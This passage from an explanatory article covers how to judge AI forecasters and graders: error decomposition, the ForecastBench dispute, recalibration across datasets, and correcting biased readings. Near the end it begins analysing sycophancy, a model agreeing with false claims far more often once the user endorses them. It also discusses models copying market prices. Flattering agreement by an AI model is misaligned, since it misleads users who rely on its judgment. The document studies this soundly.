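| Spherical rule | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so somebody who said 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204.

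The model trained on the logarithmic rule was less noisy than the one trained on the Brier score but also less well informed, so the two did about equally well overall. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score changed with the seed, but the differences in noise and information remained. They trained only once with each of the other three rules, and all the results come from one base model and one set of questions.

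Reduced bias was the largest gain for every version, though only by a small margin for Beta(8,8). Much of this gain may be specific to this set of questions. Training moved the forecasts towards lower probabilities, which helps when about 28% of events happen. The same shift could make forecasts worse on questions that mostly resolve yes.

BIN estimates a single bias for all questions, so it can miss biases that depend on the question. A forecaster who is too high on technology and equally too low on geopolitics can have a BIN bias of zero. Their errors vary from question to question without helping to predict the outcome, so BIN counts them as noise or as a lack of information. BIN's noise therefore includes more than random error, and averaging repeated forecasts from the same forecaster may not remove it. For the untrained model, taking the median of five forecasts per question lowered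 the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179. To find biases that differ by topic, an analyst would have to fit BIN to each topic separately, with enough questions in each.

### How AI forecasts go wrong on different questions

Most published evidence on this concerns models that newer ones have replaced. The measured error sizes are out of date, but the studies suggest which features of a question are worth testing on a current model.

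One such feature is whether the model has read the news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, first without any news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question's creation date. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging their accuracy gives:

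| Topic | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All topics | 64% | 62% |

News seems to have helped a lot with finance and hurt a lot with entertainment, although the bottom row shows almost no effect overall. Each topic had only 25 questions, so a change of 12 points is a difference of three correct answers per model, and some of these differences are probably chance.

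The models' written reasoning makes it more believable that news made some forecasts worse. When asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model correctly answered no, then switched to yes after it was given headlines describing such a rise as likely. Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about the show instead. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, didn't lose accuracy on any topic, so newer models may handle irrelevant news better.

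Models can also lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards yes, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards no. Only DeepSeek-R1 was fairly balanced. After correcting for these leanings, the researchers found that all six were about as accurate as a coin toss. The task was hard in an unusual way, because many of the "no" questions were altered claims from real papers, and a model had to tell the real finding from a plausible variant.

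Calibration also depended on the question's format. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of four methods would lead to an advance, its calibration error was 0.033. On the yes/no questions, every model's error was between 0.16 and 0.31. A user who had measured GPT-5.4's calibration on multiple-choice questions would have trusted its yes/no answers far too much.

All six models predicted that advances would become public later than they did, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the study included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out the slow ones. Even an unbiased forecaster would have seemed too pessimistic about the advances that were included.

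Difficulty also affects confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all now superseded. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the real probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the subject.

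When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34%, but the real figure was 10%. Within 20 years, they gave 81%, and the real figure was 92%. The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, as people also tend to be. Their scale was squeezed like the essay graders', with confidence varying too little with the thing it should measure. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their overconfidence grew by an average of 0.17 points for each extra point of difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the other six models. For Claude Haiku 3, the increase was almost exactly 1 point, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

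### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters on yes/no questions. Its main human benchmark is superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, and the question set includes the market's current probability for each.

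In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The Institute says that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. These comparisons use averages, so they would come out the same even if the AI systems and the superforecasters were biased on entirely different questions.

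Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. It also considers many of the "market" questions too close to dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

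In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, who also writes for Good Judgment, quotes the Institute confirming that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common. If a forecaster's error depends on the question, this is a serious problem, because a different mix of questions can change who appears better. ForecastBench tries to solve it by adjusting for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. This adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions.

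In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked this assumption using 423,396 forecasts. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. The Brier difference between the most and least favourable ranges of market price was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Among the strongest 90 forecasters it was 0.013. But the superforecasters' mix of questions happened to almost cancel the effect, so correcting for it changed their margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Good Judgment is right that such a comparison can go wrong, but this bias hardly affected the result. Dominus tested only for bias that depends on the market's certainty, and biases that depend on the topic or the time horizon could still matter.

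The other main objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, repeats the Institute's own finding about GPT-4.5, which was already an old model by then. When the prompt included the market price, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price, and on 26 of 122 questions they matched it exactly.

A forecaster who copies a good prediction market will get a good Brier score but will also copy the market's biases. If traders give a class of events a 90% chance and those events happen 80% of the time, every forecaster who copies the market will be 10 percentage points too high on that class. Finding the error requires comparing forecasts with outcomes separately for each class, because comparing the forecasters with the market or with each other can't reveal it.

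Dominus calculated that someone who just copied the price in the question set would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. About 75% of leaderboard entries scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The Institute's own baseline models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

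It is less clear whether anyone beat the market. Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse. This comparison is slightly harsh, because the price in the question set was ten days older and so a little less accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did significantly better than the market when considered alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), but no forecaster did after a correction for running 527 tests. Dominus argues that considering these two alone is fair, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

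In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found that leading AI models added close to zero information to the price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that the amount didn't grow with the models' scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which human forecasts are available. These results don't settle how the models arrive at their forecasts. Dominus cautions that a forecast being similar to a price is no evidence of how the forecaster produced it, and outside teams don't publish what their systems saw. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some wrote that they had used them.

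Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI put it below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. This case suggests how an AI system could reproduce a market's excessive caution, but a single decision can't establish a bias, because an event with a true probability of 92% would usually happen too.

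Hatch wants a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus already runs something similar, although Hatch points out that its professional forecasters are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. In spring 2026, ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The bots averaged −1.25, which was not significantly different from zero, compared with −20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer tournament.

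The bots' spring average combined quite different results for different types of question. They scored −2.5 on yes/no questions and −5.0 on multiple choice, but +3.5 on questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, since only nine of the 99 questions were multiple choice and 27 were numeric. A difference of this kind could not have shown up on ForecastBench, which has only yes/no questions.

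## Deciding whether a past record applies to the case in hand

Someone deciding how far to trust the Metaculus bots on a new multiple-choice question could use their average score over all 99 spring questions, though most of those were of other kinds. They could instead use the bots' average over the multiple-choice questions alone, which is lower and based on only nine questions.

### The reference-class problem

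Every case belongs to many classes. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI model for the dose of an antibiotic for a child with kidney disease. The model may have different error rates on medical questions in general, questions about drugs, children's doses and kidney patients. A class that matched the case in every detail would contain no past cases.

The probability of a proposition can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Many regard it as a problem only for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that rival interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

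In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from predicting many at once. Multicalibration helps with the second because it limits the error in every listed class, but it doesn't determine which class the pharmacist should use for this child.

The pharmacist can ignore features that have no plausible effect on the error, such as the day of the week, and keep those that probably matter, such as the patient's age. That usually still leaves a narrow class of cases with a short record.

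### Partial pooling

Suppose the model gets 10% of all medical questions wrong, and got 6 of 20 questions about children's doses wrong. The 20 questions alone suggest an error rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. The overall rate is far more precise but mostly concerns other questions. Partial pooling combines the two by treating the overall rate as a number of extra cases. If it gets the weight of 40 cases,

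estimate = (40 × 0.10 + 6) / (40 + 20) = 10 / 60 ≈ 16.7%

The narrow record counts for more as it grows. With 60 errors in 200 questions, the estimate would be 26.7%.

We pull the estimate down because the classes with the worst records got them partly through bad luck. If 50 classes all had a true error rate of 10%, there would be a 43% chance that at least one showed six or more errors in 20 questions.

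The right weight depends on how much the true error rates differ between classes. If they vary around an overall rate *r* with a standard deviation *s*, the weight is

*r*(1 − *r*) / *s*² − 1

A weight of 40 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points between classes. If the classes differed more, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the weight would fall to 8 and the estimate would rise to 24.3%. An analyst can estimate this spread from the other classes. With 20 questions per class, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so an observed standard deviation of 8.2 implies a true one of about 4.7 (8.2² − 6.7² ≈ 4.7²).

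Partial pooling improves estimates on average across classes, but it can make the estimate for a particular class worse. It treats children's doses as a class drawn at random from all the classes. If the pharmacist has a reason to expect more errors on children's doses, such as a shortage of published guidance, the error rate on other poorly documented topics is a better starting point than the overall rate. Similarly, pooling readings from a few dark-skinned oximeter patients with everybody else's would shrink the estimated difference between the groups, even though that difference has a physical cause.

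### Reweighting when the mix of cases changes

Even a long record can mislead if the cases change. Suppose an instrument has an error rate of 5% on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. On a test set of 80% easy cases and 20% hard ones, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In a workplace where 40% of cases are easy and 60% are hard, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. A user who knows the new mix can calculate this without any new reference values.

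The new figure is less certain than the old one. If the test set had 100 cases, only 20 were hard, and those 20 now determine most of the result, so the standard error rises from 2.8 to 6.2 points.

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each class stays the same. This fails when the classes are too coarse. For example, the hard cases at a specialist clinic may be harder than those in the test set. If the instrument gets 45% of them wrong, its overall error rate is 29%, but reweighting still gives 20%. The assumption also fails if something changes the errors in every class, such as a new prompt. Reweighting also can't account for a class that is missing from the test set. The user can check the assumption by getting reference values for a few dozen new cases. If 18 of 40 readings are wrong, the true error rate is almost certainly not 20%.

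### Prediction ranges and weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around a single reading. Suppose a teacher has reference scores for 99 essays that the grader has also scored. The teacher sorts the grader's errors by size, ignoring their direction, and takes the 90th smallest. If it is 11 points, a new essay that the grader scores at 76 gets a range from 65 to 87. Ranges made this way contain the reference score at least 90% of the time, whatever pattern the errors follow, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence.

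The 90% is an average over easy and hard cases. If the ranges miss 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, the new mix would double the misses from 10% to 20%, just as it doubled the error rate.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proposed in 2019, restores the average coverage by reweighting the past cases. Each case's weight is its class's share of the new mix divided by that class's share of the old one: 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for an easy case and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for a hard one. The new case is weighted the same way and treated as if its error were infinitely large. The range then extends to the smallest error size for which past cases with errors no larger than that make up at least 90% of the total weight.

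This can leave very little data. With 100 past cases, the past weights add up to 100, and a new hard case adds 3, for a total of 103. Cases beyond the range can make up at most 10% of that total, or 10.3. The new case counts for 3 of this, which leaves room for only two of the 20 hard cases, so the width of the range depends on a few extreme errors. If the new case came from a class more than about 11 times as common as before, its weight would exceed 10% of the total and the range would be infinite.

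Users often don't know the classes or their shares. They can train a second model to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from its output, but the guarantee depends on those weights being right and on errors within each class staying the same. Even with perfect weights, the method restores coverage only on average over the new mix, so it may still miss too many hard cases.

A guarantee for each class requires a separate calculation for each. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried this with small models that could decline to answer. The standard method sets one confidence threshold to keep the error rate among answered questions below a limit. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. Salem and colleagues set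 a threshold for each group, and used a broader group's threshold where the narrow one had too few cases. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10% takes at least 29 cases, even if none is an error. On one set of science questions, two of their three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

### Whether confidence corrections survive a change of questions

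A user can also correct a model's reported confidence by comparing past confidence with past results and fitting a rule, which might turn every 95% into 70%. Several studies from 2026 fitted such rules on one kind of question and tested them on another. Most used small open-weight models, so the effect sizes may not hold for the strongest current models.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests two corrections that need no answer key, because they learn from whether a model gives the same answer twice. The simpler one adjusts the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The other first trains a new confidence score on the model's internal state. The table shows the average calibration error after each kind of change.

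| What changed | No correction | Simple correction | Correction with a trained score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language of the maths problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Set of maths problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Set of science or general-knowledge questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

Both corrections still worked fairly well after the change of language. When Zollo and colleagues fitted and tested the simple one on the same set of maths problems, its error was only 0.045, but it did more harm than good when they applied it to a different set.

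Superficial changes to the text can matter as well. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting text in capitals cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction based on the normal text reduced the calibration error to 0.169, while one based on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The first correction thus achieved 63% of the improvement that the second did. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the figure was about 38%.

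Changes in difficulty can do more damage. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) swapped rules for correcting Llama 3.1 8B's confidence between a standard set of school maths problems, on which the model was 82% accurate, and a harder set, on which it was 35% accurate. The rule from the standard set reduced calibration error on the harder set by 0.209. But the rule from the harder set raised the error on the standard set by 0.189, from 0.166 to about 0.36, probably because it lowered high confidence that was mostly justified there.

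*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which examines the confidence that a model's wording conveys, reports more encouraging results. Corrections fitted on each of three datasets helped on the other two, for all three measures of confidence in the study, and sometimes helped more than corrections fitted on the dataset being tested.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state better probabilities, using only maths problems. Their smaller model's calibration error fell from 0.208 to 0.028 on maths, from 0.276 to 0.082 on trivia, and from 0.419 to 0.093 on graduate-level science. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which it answered only 5% correctly, the error fell from 0.720 to 0.296. Somebody who had measured the trained model only on maths would have expected much smaller errors in the other subjects.

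### When even the ranking fails

All these corrections adjust how much confidence to place in an answer, and most keep the answers ranked in the same order. They can't help if that ranking is no better than chance. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in medicine. The measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% of the time if confidence is useless. For the older model Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 78% on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 89% on a broader set of health and biology questions, but 51% on specialist questions. Five correction methods, including one that reweighted the old questions to resemble the new ones, reached 51% at best.

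She and her colleagues call this ranking "calibration", but it differs from probability calibration, which the model could have achieved on the specialist questions by giving every answer 15% confidence.

The failure matters in practice because a common way to save time is to look up documents only when the model's confidence is low. Giving the model relevant documents raised its accuracy on the specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no confidence threshold did better than looking them up every time.

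Some of the failure was unavoidable. Each specialist question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right, and about two thirds of the model's right answers may have been lucky guesses. No confidence score can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. But luck doesn't explain the results for stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% of the specialist questions right, yet a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 41% of the time. For Qwen3.7-Plus, this second measure fell from 87% on the licensing exam to 61% on the specialist questions, and for GLM-5.1 it fell from 84% to 54%. For Kimi-K2.6, it was already 46% on the licensing exam, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Each set had only 200 questions, so each figure could be off by several points.

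### What a model update does to an old record

A record belongs to a particular version of a model, used with a particular prompt and set of tools. After an update, it is evidence about a related instrument rather than the current one. The nearest evidence on what can go wrong comes from Ma and colleagues, who moved corrections from one model to another, a bigger change than most updates. A rule based on Qwen3-4B's answers to the easier maths problems raised Llama's calibration error on the same problems from 0.166 to about 0.62. On the harder problems, the same kind of transfer lowered Llama's error from 0.622 to about 0.10.

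Checking that the overall error rate has stayed the same after an update isn't enough. An update could raise the error rate on easy cases from 5% to 10% and lower it on hard cases from 30% to 10%. On a test set of 80% easy and 20% hard cases, the overall rate would still be 10%, although the new version would make twice as many mistakes on easy cases.

An easy check is to run both versions on the same 200 cases. If their answers differ on only 12, the user needs reference values for just those 12 to find which version made more mistakes and where, because they are equally right or wrong on the rest.

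The user can also combine the old record with new cases through partial pooling. If the old version had an error rate of 10% and the user gives that record the weight of 40 cases, it counts as 4 errors. Two errors in 50 new cases then suggest an error rate of (4 + 2) / 90, or 6.7%. The weight should be small if earlier updates changed the error rate a lot.

### Whether a track record alone can justify relying on an opaque system

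The methods so far assume that somebody can tell which differences between old and new cases matter. That assumption is hard to defend when nobody understands how the system works. For this reason, Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone can't justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. He calls inferring reliability from past success alone "brute induction".

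He argues that the record of deep learning in general is no help, partly because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Testing a particular model on data it hasn't seen gives only limited evidence, because those data usually come from the same source as the training data, and models that do equally well on them can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that a test set can contain only a small share of them. Scientists could work out which unusual cases would make the model fail if they understood it, but because it is opaque, they can't establish the conditions under which its record holds.

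Duede then asks whether a model could earn trust in the way that a scientific instrument does. He distinguishes two kinds:

- Physically mediated instruments, such as a mercury thermometer or a Geiger counter, depend on a causal process that links the reading to the world. Users needn't understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes without knowing how the lenses magnified.
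- Theoretically mediated instruments, such as a computer simulation, carry out a procedure. Users can rely on them because somebody knows which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold.

In Duede's view, people can't trust a deep learning model in the way they trust a thermometer or a human expert. The model is a mathematical function, so its reliability doesn't come from a physical process like the expansion of mercury. Its developers can write the function down but don't know what principles it applies, and people can't examine its reasons as they could an expert's. Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on models, but that the justification must be of a new kind, perhaps from experiments on the models themselves. He also accepts that opacity doesn't matter when somebody can verify the output independently.

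Physical instruments differ less sharply from opaque models than this suggests. Engineers understand well how a pulse oximeter works, yet its good average record still hid its errors on dark skin. The physics gave them a reason to test the effect of skin pigment and to expect the error to grow as oxygen levels fell. Users of an opaque model have fewer such reasons, so they have to vary more input features to find the ones that affect its errors.

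Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that when an instrument learns, its training data and modelling choices become part of the measurement. Two systems trained to measure the same quantity may measure it in systematically different ways. Explaining one output may not show whether the measurement is valid. The scientists who use the system often don't know how it fails outside the setting where its makers tested it.

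Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is a special problem. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted view that modern science requires trust in people who can answer for their work, and argues that opaque AI undermines that trust. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without such trust, and offers the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and gives up the principle that such knowledge can't be strongly opaque. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares users of opaque AI to laypeople who rely on experts.

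### Deferring to an AI model as an authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that when an AI is a recognised authority, its answer should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view rests on the AI's track record. If the AI is right more often than the user, a user who mixes in their own judgment risks being wrong more often.

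Lange rejects this view because the authority may have missed something the user knows, and a good record makes the omission harder to notice. Users who always defer may also lose the ability to recognise a bad source. And if the model gives no reasons, they abandon their own grounds for a belief without getting any in return. He proposes that users count the model's answer as one reason among others. By default they should defer to a proven authority, but they should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

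- the question lies outside the area in which the model has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or model disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the model plausibly didn't consider

A preemptionist could reply that people will use the fourth exception too often because they tend to overrate their own reasons. Each side is partly right. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and a doctor 80%, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the model is right with probability (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69%. The doctor should therefore adopt the model's answer, as the preemptionist says, but with much less confidence than the model's record suggests. When they agree, the answer is right 97% of the time. A doctor who discarded their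 own judgment would be 90% confident in both cases.

The result changes if the patient belongs to a class on which the model is right only 60% of the time and the doctor is still right 80% of the time. When they disagree about such a patient, the doctor is right 73% of the time. The model's track record is therefore a reason to defer to it only if that record is better than the doctor's on cases like the one in hand. Deciding which cases are alike is the reference-class problem again.

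## Correcting and discounting a single answer

Once a user has decided which past cases resemble the current one, they can use the record of those cases to correct the new reading. But the correction usually increases the random error, and it adds an error of its own that more readings can't reduce.

### Inverting a reading

Suppose the invented essay grader gives a long essay 76. Long essays get an average reading of 26 + 0.7 × true score, so the teacher works backwards:

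(76 − 26) / 0.7 = 71.4

The correction also divides the random error by 0.7, which raises the error's standard deviation from 5 points to 7.1. The grader understates the differences between essays, and restoring them to full size enlarges the random error as well. If the slope were 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 5 points to 50.

The figure of 71.4 uses nothing but the reading. If the teacher also knows that true scores in this class average 65 with a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

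estimate = (71.4 / 7.1² + 65 / 10²) / (1 / 7.1² + 1 / 10²) = 69.3

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1 / √(1 / 7.1² + 1 / 10²), or 5.8. It gives about two thirds of the weight to the reading and one third to the class.

Whether to use the class average depends on what the estimate is for. In a class with an average of 75, the same essay with the same reading would come out at 72.6. That is the better guess about the essay, but a student could fairly object to losing three points because of their classmates. When assigning marks, the teacher may prefer 71.4 despite its larger error.

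### What repetition can't remove

So far the teacher has treated the 6-point bonus for length as exactly known. Suppose the calibration study put it at 6 ± 3. Guidelines from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn against confusing the size of an error with the uncertainty of its correction, which measures how poorly we know what correction is needed. Here the teacher subtracts 6 points and carries forward an uncertainty of 3.

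If σ is the random error of one reading, *n* the number of independent readings, *u* the uncertainty of the correction and *b* the slope, the error of the corrected average is

√(σ² / *n* + *u*²) / *b*

Only the first term shrinks with repetition.

| Gradings of the same essay | Error if the bonus is 6 ± 3 | Error a naive user would claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
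| Unlimited | 4.3 | 0 |

The two terms are equal when *n* = σ² / *u*², which is about three gradings here. After that, the teacher's time is better spent on calibration. Going from 25 gradings to 100 lowers the error from 4.5 to 4.3. Quadrupling the number of essays in the calibration study would halve *u* and lower the error with 25 gradings to 2.6.

The slope is also uncertain, which can make *u* depend on the input. If the slope is 0.70 ± 0.03 and the calibration essays had an average true score of 67, that uncertainty adds only 0.2 points of error to the corrected score of an essay worth 71.4, but 1.2 points for one worth 95.

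The GUM recommends correcting for known effects, but Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, objects that it doesn't explain in detail how to do this, and derives a procedure from Bayesian probability theory. One of its tools is marginalisation, which means averaging over all the values an unknown quantity, such as the length bonus, might have. Pavese (2013), in *Why should correction values be better known than the measurand true value?*, argues that nobody can know the true value of a correction more precisely than the true value of the thing being measured. On this view, there is no useful distinction between corrections and the other uncertain inputs to a measurement. The essay grader illustrates this because the length bonus comes from the same kind of imperfect human scores that the teacher is trying to predict.

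### Correct, widen, move the threshold or refuse

Metrologists still disagree about when a known bias is worth correcting. Some laboratory assessors treat correction as compulsory. Font Avila (2026), in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, argues that the standards leave the choice to the people measuring, and that it should depend on the accuracy they need. In one example, a dial thermometer marked in steps of 5 °C is calibrated against a much better thermometer. The 95% margin is 0.58 °C if the better thermometer's known correction is applied, and 0.59 °C if the correction is ignored and that thermometer is assumed only to be within its permitted error. The correction makes little difference because nearly all the uncertainty comes from reading the dial.

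In other cases a correction makes a large difference. The University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* describes a laboratory pipette that turned out to deliver 10.006 ml. Measuring that volume reduced the calibration uncertainty from 0.017 ml to 0.0018 ml.

Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, advises removing the cause of a bias if possible. If not, it recommends correcting only when the bias can be reliably measured and the correction suits every sample the method covers. It generally advises against correcting a bias whose cause is unknown. As a rough rule, correcting reduces the error when the estimated bias is more than about 1.4 times its uncertainty, *u*. Correcting leaves an error of about *u*, while not correcting leaves the real bias, which the estimate tends to exceed because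 its own error adds to its square. By this rule, a length bonus of 6 ± 3 points is large enough to correct, but one of 3 ± 3 is not. In the second case the teacher could take off part of the 3 points, for the same reason that partial pooling pulls an estimate towards the overall average.

Widening the uncertainty without correcting is right when the user knows that an effect exists but not its direction. A teacher might know that AI graders often respond to length, with some favouring long essays and others marking them down. If the effect is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to +6 points, its standard deviation is 6 / √3, or 3.5. The teacher then inverts the reading without adjusting for length, getting (76 − 20) / 0.7 = 80, and widens the error from 7.1 to 8.7.

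Widening the uncertainty instead of correcting the reading makes less sense when the direction of the error is known, although people do it for practical reasons. A factory may have an automatic gauge whose software nobody can change, and correcting thousands of readings by hand would introduce mistakes. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, found that some industrial users were adding the bias to the other uncertainties as if it were random. When the bias is twice the standard deviation of the remaining error, a nominal 95% interval calculated this way covers the true value nearly 100% of the time, so it is wider than necessary. Adding the bias at a later step instead produces an interval that covers the true value less than 80% of the time.

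Phillips and colleagues propose leaving the biased reading as it is and correcting only the interval around it, which makes the interval lopsided. For the long essay, the corrected 95% range is about 71.4 ± 16.7. The uncorrected reading is 4.6 points higher, so the teacher would report 76, plus 12 or minus 21. Either way, the range is about 55 to 88.

Widening a symmetric interval to cover a known bias also creates a problem for the next user. Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster (2019) show in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* that the most common formula for this does not produce a standard uncertainty, and that nobody should use the result in further calculations or put it on a calibration certificate. For example, a school that averaged the scores of 25 long essays might assume that the whole widened uncertainty would shrink fivefold, but averaging does not shrink the part that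 represents the bias.

If the reading is only used for a yes/no decision, moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting the reading. Suppose students need a true score of 70 to get into an advanced course. An essay worth exactly 70 reads 69 on average if it is short and 75 if it is long, so the teacher can set the cut-off at 69 for short essays and 75 for long ones. The threshold can also take into account what the teacher knows about the class and how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the class with an average of 65, a long essay that reads 76 has only a 45% chance of being worth 70 or more, and the chance reaches 50% at a reading of about 77. If wrongly admitting a student is three times as bad as wrongly turning one away, the teacher should require a 75% chance, which means a reading of about 81. The factory with the locked software can also move its threshold, because it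 can usually set its own limits for accepting a part.

A user is right to reject a reading when no value it could take would change the decision, or when the user has no basis for correcting it. An instrument with an error of 30 points would reduce the teacher's initial uncertainty only from 10 points to 9.5. If the calibration study didn't include the essay's language, the instrument's bias on that essay is unknown, and guessing a correction would only hide that. In both cases the teacher has to read the essay.

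### An adviser who leans towards the asker

Eurachem's first choice is to remove the cause of a bias, which is often possible when the bias comes from the asker's own opinion. Before explaining how, it helps to work out how much harm this bias, called sycophancy, does.

Suppose a model agrees with true claims 90% of the time. It agrees with false claims 20% of the time when asked neutrally, but 60% of the time when the user has endorsed them. By Bayes' theorem, the model's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio:

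(chance of agreeing if the claim is true) / (chance of agreeing if it is false)

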